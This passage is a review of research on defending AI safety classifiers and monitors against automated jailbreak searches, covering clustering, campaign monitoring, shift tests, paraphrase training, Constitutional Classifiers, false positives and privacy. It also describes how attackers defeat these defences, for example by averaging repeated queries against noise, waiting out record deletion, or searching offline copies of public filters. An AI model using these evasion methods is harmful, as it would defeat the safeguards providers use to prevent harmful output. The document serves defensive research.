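Brown and colleagues hid attacks among harmless conversations and counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests:

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
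|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |

They report that the monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. These figures don't show that, since the gap is about 11 points in the lower rows and between 6 and 12 in the upper ones. But a large service may have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each hostile one. A 1.47% refusal rate would also mean refusing 14,700 of every million harmless conversations.

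Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full knowledge of how it worked. The monitor also caught ordinary attempts to trick the model, because the attackers reused variations of the same text across accounts. Brown and colleagues used the failures to improve the design, but acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

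### Clustering against automated searches

Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, adapted Brown and colleagues' design to the kind of search the Institute had reported. Whenever a cluster reached five queries, a second language model classified it as harmful or not. If the cluster was classified as harmful, the system blocked every later query that fell into it.

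Two automated searches were tested on 35 harmful requests. The Institute's search succeeded on 77% of them when the classifier judged each query separately, and on none when queries were clustered. The other search's success rate fell from 80% to 9%. Once the system had blocked the relevant clusters, the searches received only refusals, which gave them no information to guide the next query.

Adaptive attackers overcame the defence, with success rates of up to 100%.

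The runs that measured attack success contained no harmless traffic, so the defence didn't have to find the attack among other users' queries. Sabolić and colleagues also built the classifiers from general-purpose models with written instructions, whereas the strongest deployed filters use models trained for the task. They counted an attack as successful if the system allowed the harmful request, and nobody judged the reply. The study shows that clustering can stop searches that don't try to evade it, and that a provider shouldn't rely on clustering alone. Because of these limits, it doesn't show how often a search, evasive or not, would succeed against a commercial service.

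### Looking for a change in the traffic

A provider can also test a whole batch of traffic without sorting it into suspected campaigns. A two-sample test compares the batch with a sample of ordinary traffic and estimates whether both could have come from the same source. Suppose 1% of ordinary queries have some unusual feature. In a batch of 10,000, a provider would expect about 100 such queries, with a standard deviation of 10. If the batch contains 150, the traffic has almost certainly changed, although no single query is suspicious. In a batch of 100, the same 50% increase would raise the expected count from 1 to 1.5, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

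*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies this idea to a language model's hidden states, the numbers it calculates while reading a prompt. The test needs an attack-free reference sample but no examples of attacks. On a public collection of attack prompts, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. It also identifies which features of the hidden states differ, which gives investigators somewhere to start. A batch alarm alone doesn't identify the accounts responsible.

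Traffic can also change for innocent reasons, such as an election or the start of a school term. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, measured this problem with a monitor that compares a safety classifier's recent scores with an earlier sample. The monitor looks for the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

D = largest value of |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|

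Here F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. If 80% of the reference scores but only 55% of the recent scores are at or below 0.5, D is at least 0.25. The monitor detected 86.8% of the changes that Leong introduced, after about 40 queries on average. These were large changes, mostly from harmless to harmful prompts, and a search hidden in ordinary traffic would be harder to notice. On mixed traffic like a real service's, false alarms rose 5.4-fold unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on representative queries.

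### A second classifier as a warning signal

Leong also tested whether a second classifier can detect attacks that succeed against the first. An attacker who searches against one model may produce an input that another model still scores as harmful, so a large difference between the two scores suggests an attack. In the main test, the second classifier flagged 37 of 49 harmful inputs that the first had scored as safe after an attack. GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose language model used in the same role, flagged 41 of 49 attack inputs and 7 of 1,000 harmless ones.

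With only 49 inputs, the language model's true detection rate could be as low as 71%. The attacks used the first classifier's gradients, so the figures may not apply to black-box searches. An attacker who also had access to the second classifier did much better, bringing both scores below 0.5 for 11 of 20 prompts. The comparison is therefore most useful if outsiders can't query or copy the second classifier. A provider could also record disagreements between the two classifiers for each account, since several would be stronger evidence than one.

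Leong also found that some models reason at length before giving a verdict and return nothing if the provider sets their output limit too low. With a limit of 16 tokens, three such models gave no valid score for any of 100 inputs. Software that replaces a missing score with a default can hide this failure.

### Privacy and wrongly blocked users

Stateful detection requires a provider to keep information about queries that it could otherwise delete. Chen and colleagues warn that storing queries longer than necessary creates privacy risks, and their encoder reduces the amount stored. Blacklight's hashes reveal still less, and a million fingerprints take up about 2 GB. Monitoring conversations is more intrusive. Brown and colleagues' system keeps suspicious conversations so that a language model can read them alongside other users' conversations.

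Deleting records sooner protects users but helps a patient attacker. If Blacklight deletes its records once a day, an attacker who stops at each rejection and resumes after the next deletion needs 1,092 days, or about three years, to complete the fastest of the five attacks. With hourly deletion, the same number of pauses would take 45 days. For image searches like these, a provider could therefore delete records daily and still make waiting impractical. Nobody has published a similar calculation for a search on a language model's filter. A provider that wants to connect conversations over several weeks has to store them for that long.

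Wrongly blocking users may be the larger problem. In Sabolić and colleagues' test, clustering raised the share of harmless queries blocked from 0.35% to 3.5%. Once the system blocks a cluster, it refuses everyone whose queries fall into it, including people unconnected with the attack. An attacker can also cause these errors deliberately. In one test, an attacker who sent 0.1% of the traffic raised the false positive rate by 5.2 percentage points.

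False alarms probably most affect people with good reasons to send many similar queries about sensitive subjects, such as content moderators, nurses and safety researchers. Waiting for a second alarm before acting protects someone flagged by chance, but it does little for a nurse who asks about overdoses every day, because the same work will set off the next alarm too.

The harm an error does depends on how the provider responds: a rejected query briefly delays an honest user, while a ban can make them lose their work. Anthropic reports that banned users filed 52,000 appeals between July and December 2025 and that it overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3% of the number of appeals. This is not a false positive rate for stateful detection, because the bans had many causes and some wrongly banned users may not have appealed, but it does show that wrongful bans happen on a deployed service. A provider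 can limit them by following a first alarm with a more careful check, rejecting queries while the evidence is weak, and banning only accounts that a person has reviewed.

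## Can a classifier be built so that the search gains less?

Monitoring makes a search riskier for the attacker but doesn't move the filter's decision boundary. A provider can also change the classifier itself by training it to bring the boundary closer to the written policy, revealing less in each answer, or combining several classifiers.

### Training a guard to judge paraphrases alike

If a guard's verdict depends on wording, a search can get harmful text accepted without making it less harmful. Pinneri and Louizos therefore trained the six guards from their paraphrase test to give every version of an answer the same score. The method needs no human labels. The guard scores a set of paraphrases, p₁ to pₙ, and the training program calculates a single target T from those scores. Training then reduces

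loss = (|p₁ − T| + |p₂ − T| + … + |pₙ − T|) / n

With the mean score of a set of paraphrases as the target, the guards drifted towards calling everything safe and lost accuracy. Pinneri and Louizos therefore chose a target that depends on how the scores are spread. If most scores are low and a few are much higher, the target is the 25th percentile. If most are high and a few are much lower, it is the 75th. For example, suppose five paraphrases get safety scores of 0.2, 0.25, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, where 1 means safe and anything below 0.5 leads to rejection. Their mean is 0.47, but most of the scores are low, so the target is the 25th percentile, 0.25.

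In the table, the flip rate is the share of answers for which at least one paraphrase changed the verdict, averaged over answers that the guard first scored as unsafe, ambiguous and safe. Accuracy is measured on BeaverTails, a public set of labelled chatbot answers.

| Guard | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
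| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

On average, the flip rate fell by 58% and accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points. ShieldGemma 2B had the lowest flip rate after training but still misjudged about half of the test answers. The training target comes from the guard's own scores, so if a guard rates most versions of a harmful answer as safe, training also raises the few safety scores that were correctly low.

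The paraphrases were also imperfect. The same small language model wrote them and checked that they kept the meaning. On a standard test set rated by humans, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were equivalent by Pinneri and Louizos's criterion. Accepting only the pairs it was most confident about raised this to 92% but missed more than 90% of the equivalent pairs. Training on pairs that differ in meaning teaches a guard to ignore differences that may matter.

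Pinneri and Louizos also tried styles that the training had not included, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. Flips became rarer for all six guards when the answer was first scored as clearly unsafe, but more common for three of them when it was first scored as clearly safe.

They designed the method for natural variation in wording, and say that it doesn't address deliberate attacks. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports tests in which paraphrase training gave weak and inconsistent protection against attacks, and made some search-ranking models easier to manipulate. An attacker needs to find only one paraphrase that changes the verdict. If the share of such paraphrases falls from one in 20 to one in 50, an attacker who tries paraphrases at random needs 50 attempts on average instead of 20.

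### Image encoders that resist small changes

LAION's detector of sexual images is easy to mislead because a slight change to the pixels can move the vector that CLIP calculates for a picture a long way. Croce and colleagues retrained CLIP's image encoder to reduce

loss = largest value of ‖old(x) − new(x + δ)‖²

Here old(x) is the original encoder's vector for an unaltered image, new(x + δ) is the retrained encoder's vector for a perturbed copy, and δ may change each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its range. At each step, an attack searches for the perturbation that moves the vector furthest, and training then reduces that movement. The new vectors stay close to the old ones, so the retrained encoder can replace the original in existing systems.

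Croce and colleagues used the encoder in a simple detector that gives each picture the label of the most similar one in a small labelled collection. They then attacked it with perturbations of up to 8/255, twice the size used in training:

| Detector | Safe images accepted | Unsafe images caught | Unsafe images caught under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's | 98.2% | 99.6% | 28.2% |
| Simple detector, ordinary CLIP | 95.4% | 99.4% | 4.2% |
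| Simple detector, retrained CLIP | 92.2% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| LAION's and retrained CLIP combined | 89.6% | 99.8% | 91.0% |

The retrained encoder accepts six percentage points fewer safe images than LAION's detector. Only about half of that loss comes from the retraining, because the same simple detector with ordinary CLIP already accepts 2.8 points fewer than LAION's. The loss is still high for a large service. Out of a million harmless images like those in the test, LAION's detector would reject 18,000, the retrained one 78,000 and the combination 104,000.

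Training of this kind increases the distance from most unsafe images to the boundary, so a search has to change the picture more to reach it, but the search can still get there. Aithal and Li ran HopSkipJump against six networks from RobustBench, a public collection of models hardened against attack, and it produced an image with the intended label every time. The search starts from an image that already has that label, and the test didn't limit how much the result could differ from the original. Someone who doesn't mind visible changes to a prohibited picture gets around much of the protection in the same way.

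### Revealing less in each answer

A score with three decimal places can carry almost ten bits of information, compared with one for a yes-or-no answer. Withholding scores therefore slows a search, but HopSkipJump and the UK AI Security Institute's search against deployed filters both used only yes-or-no decisions. Developers who apply their own thresholds to a moderation service would also lose the scores they need.

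Aithal and Li propose a defence for classifiers that report probabilities or labels. When the highest probability is below a chosen threshold, the defence adds random noise to all the probabilities before reporting the result. This makes some answers near the boundary unreliable, which disrupts the search, but it affects few ordinary photographs. On ImageNet, a threshold of 0.3 reduced the networks' accuracy by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. Four label-only attacks succeeded on 90% to 100% of 100 images without the defence and on none with it. With a threshold of 0.1, their success rates ranged from 0% to 34%.

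These settings don't carry over to a safety filter. ImageNet networks have 1,000 classes, so their highest probability can be very low. With two classes, allowed and blocked, the higher probability is always at least 0.5, so a level of 0.3 would never trigger the noise. The operator would have to add noise to scores in a band around the threshold, which would probably affect more ordinary inputs than the noise does on ImageNet.

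Suppose a filter rejects inputs that score 0.5 or more and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to scores between 0.4 and 0.6. It would then reject an input with a true score of 0.52 only 58% of the time, instead of always. A search that bisects the line between an accepted and a rejected input would often discard the wrong half. A method that estimates slopes would average many nearly random answers.

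The attacker can respond by sending the same input repeatedly and taking the majority answer. If d is the distance between the true score and the threshold and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the majority is right 95% of the time after roughly

n = 4.25 × (σ / d)²

queries. For a true score of 0.52, that is about 106. For 0.51 it is 425, because halving the distance quadruples the number. Noise therefore multiplies the cost of each answer near the boundary, but a patient attacker can pay it. Aithal and Li tested attackers who raised their query limit or changed their step size, but not attackers who averaged repeated answers, so the success rates near zero may not hold against them. The operator could make the noise depend on the input, so that identical queries always get the same answer, but the attacker could then average over near copies.

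A provider can easily notice repetition, and more than half of those 106 queries would be flagged. Noise is therefore much more useful to a provider that counts flags than to one that doesn't.

Noise also creates new false negatives. The filter in the example would always reject an input with a true score of 0.58 if there were no noise, but with noise it accepts the input 21% of the time. Someone who sends the input ten times therefore has a 91% chance of at least one acceptance. An operator could let the noise turn acceptances into rejections but never the reverse, but this would produce more false positives.

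### Several classifiers around one model

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a language model to answer prohibited requests. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about which content is allowed and which is forbidden. A language model writes examples of both kinds, other programs translate, reword and disguise them, and the developers train the classifiers on the results. When the policy changes, the developers can edit the rules and generate new examples. The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones because they teach the classifier what not to block.

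One classifier checks the user's request. A second scores the reply after every token and stops the reply if the score passes a threshold. In a sample of attacks from human testers, 14% succeeded against the model's safety training alone, 2% when Anthropic added the first classifier, and 0.5% with both classifiers.

In automated tests on requests about chemical weapons, the classifiers cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the share of ordinary conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in the sample of 5,000. Refusals rose more for harmless questions about chemistry. The classifiers also needed 23.7% more computation.

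Human testers also spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most prohibited requests in a subject, and none succeeded. But they were attacking an earlier prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so their failure is weak evidence about the version that refused an extra 0.38%. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bug bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak.

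The January 2026 successor, described by Cunningham and colleagues, evaluates each reply together with the request that prompted it. A probe screens all traffic by computing a weighted sum of the protected model's internal activations. It averages its output over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. If the result looks suspicious, a separate language model trained as a classifier examines the exchange, and the system bases its decision on an average of the two raw scores, weighted nearly equally. For example, with equal weights and a threshold of 0, a probe score of 1 and a classifier score of −2 average −0.5, so the exchange continues.

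The first stage can be oversensitive, because a false alarm there only triggers a second check. The probe adds almost no computation, since the model has already calculated the activations. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

Testers attacked four versions. A "serious flaw" is an attack that obtained harmful detail on more than five of the eight test questions.

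| System | Computation relative to the previous generation | Serious flaws found | Test queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Request and reply judged together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and well established. Anthropic estimates that the final system uses about 1% as much computation as one of its large models. The gain in robustness is less certain. At the previous generation's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 serious flaws in 198,000 queries, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The final round took an estimated 1,736 hours and produced no universal jailbreak.

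Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first system's 0.38%. The drop is about a third compared with the rebuilt previous generation in the table.

With escalation, the second classifier examines only what the probe passes on, so it cannot catch an attack that the probe scores as harmless. Developers therefore have to set the probe's threshold low enough to catch nearly all attacks, which is why the probe passes on far more traffic than the system finally flags.

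### Do the layers miss the same things?

Two classifiers that each miss 10% of harmful requests will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they make the same errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores on attacks were less correlated with the separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also worked better than combining two classifiers.

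Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found much less benefit from combining monitors. The test used 344 harmful requests that a language model refused when the aim was stated bluntly but answered when the wording was softer. The best of seven monitors let through 153. Karne then paired the monitors so that a flag from either one counted, and adjusted the thresholds to keep the total false positive rate at 1%. No pair did better than the best single monitor. Averaging scores helped only one of the 21 pairs, and all seven monitors together let through 184.

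Both results can be right. Anthropic trained its classifiers to detect one narrow set of dangers, using examples of harmful requests disguised in many ways. Karne tested general-purpose monitors, which all treated blunt wording as a sign of harm and so tended to miss the same requests. A second layer is useful when its mistakes differ from the first layer's, and an operator can check this by counting how often both miss the same input.

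### Retraining on examples near the boundary

Markov and colleagues had people label inputs that their classifier was unsure about. *DARWIN* (2026) describes an automated way to find useful training examples. A program alters a training prompt until the guard misclassifies it or the attempts run out, and the guard then trains on the altered prompt with the correct label. The program alters both harmful and harmless prompts so that the guard doesn't learn to treat an unusual format as a sign of harm.

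Correcting the examples that a search has found moves the boundary, and can create errors elsewhere. Suppose content is harmful if its first feature, x, exceeds 0.5, and the second feature, y, is a matter of style. A classifier wrongly takes style into account and rejects an input if x − y exceeds 0.2. A search finds the harmful input (0.7, 0.6), which the classifier accepts. The developer retrains, and the classifier now rejects an input if x − 0.5y exceeds 0.2:

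| Input | Correct answer | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.6) | reject | accept | reject |
| (0.7, 1.1) | reject | accept | accept |
| (0.4, 0.3) | accept | accept | reject |

Retraining corrected the example but left a similar error further out and created a false positive. A classifier that ignored style and rejected inputs only when x exceeded 0.5 would still have a boundary, but a search along it would find only permitted content. Retraining is meant to close the gap between the boundary and the policy, but a few corrected examples may not do that. Sharma and colleagues report that training language models on successful attacks did not generalise reliably, for instance from ordinary text to code.

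Karne's experiments show how much the choice of examples matters. Karne started with Qwen3Guard and 450 harmful requests, and set each version's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chatbot prompts. The second column covers 105 new requests that the protected model would have answered. The third covers harmless requests worded indirectly, and the fourth covers harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer program. The last covers 24 unfamiliar test sets.

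| Training examples | New harmful requests caught | Indirect harmless requests flagged | Harmless questions with alarming words flagged | Harmful prompts caught in other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests as first written | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests, each in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, each in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
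| The same, plus harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% |

When all the indirectly worded training examples were harmful, the guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless examples with the same wordings removed most of the resulting false positives. A common remedy for false positives is to add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, but this eliminated the gain on unfamiliar tests. Most of those prompts were indirect, so the guard learned to treat indirect wording as safe.

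The last column is the better guide to new attacks, because the same process produced the wordings for training and for the 105 test requests. In that column, the most balanced training raised detection from 44% to 55%. This is useful, but a search can still find many wordings that the classifier misses.

### Is a better classifier enough?

Filters have improved, and the successor to Constitutional Classifiers shows that a narrow filter can be strong without refusing many ordinary users. But experienced attackers still get through. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside their test programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without a probe, using substantial effort and automated tools. UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (December 2025) reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found weaknesses in every system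 it tested. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute's team later needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot.

The low price of a search is another reason not to rely on the classifier alone. The institute's search of Anthropic's filter cost only a few hundred dollars. A classifier that made the search ten times longer would raise the bill to a few thousand dollars, which many attackers could afford. If the provider also banned each account after 51 queries, the same improvement would raise the number of accounts needed from about 13,000 to 130,000. Much of the value of a better classifier therefore depends on monitoring. Sharma and colleagues recommend monitoring for new jailbreaks and responding to them rapidly.

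The claim that monitoring is indispensable is well supported for services that answer unlimited queries and where one successful method can produce many harmful answers. It doesn't apply when the classifier is public, as LAION's detector and many guard models are, because an attacker can search on a private copy that the operator can't monitor. The operator then has to rely on the classifier's own robustness or keep part of the system private.
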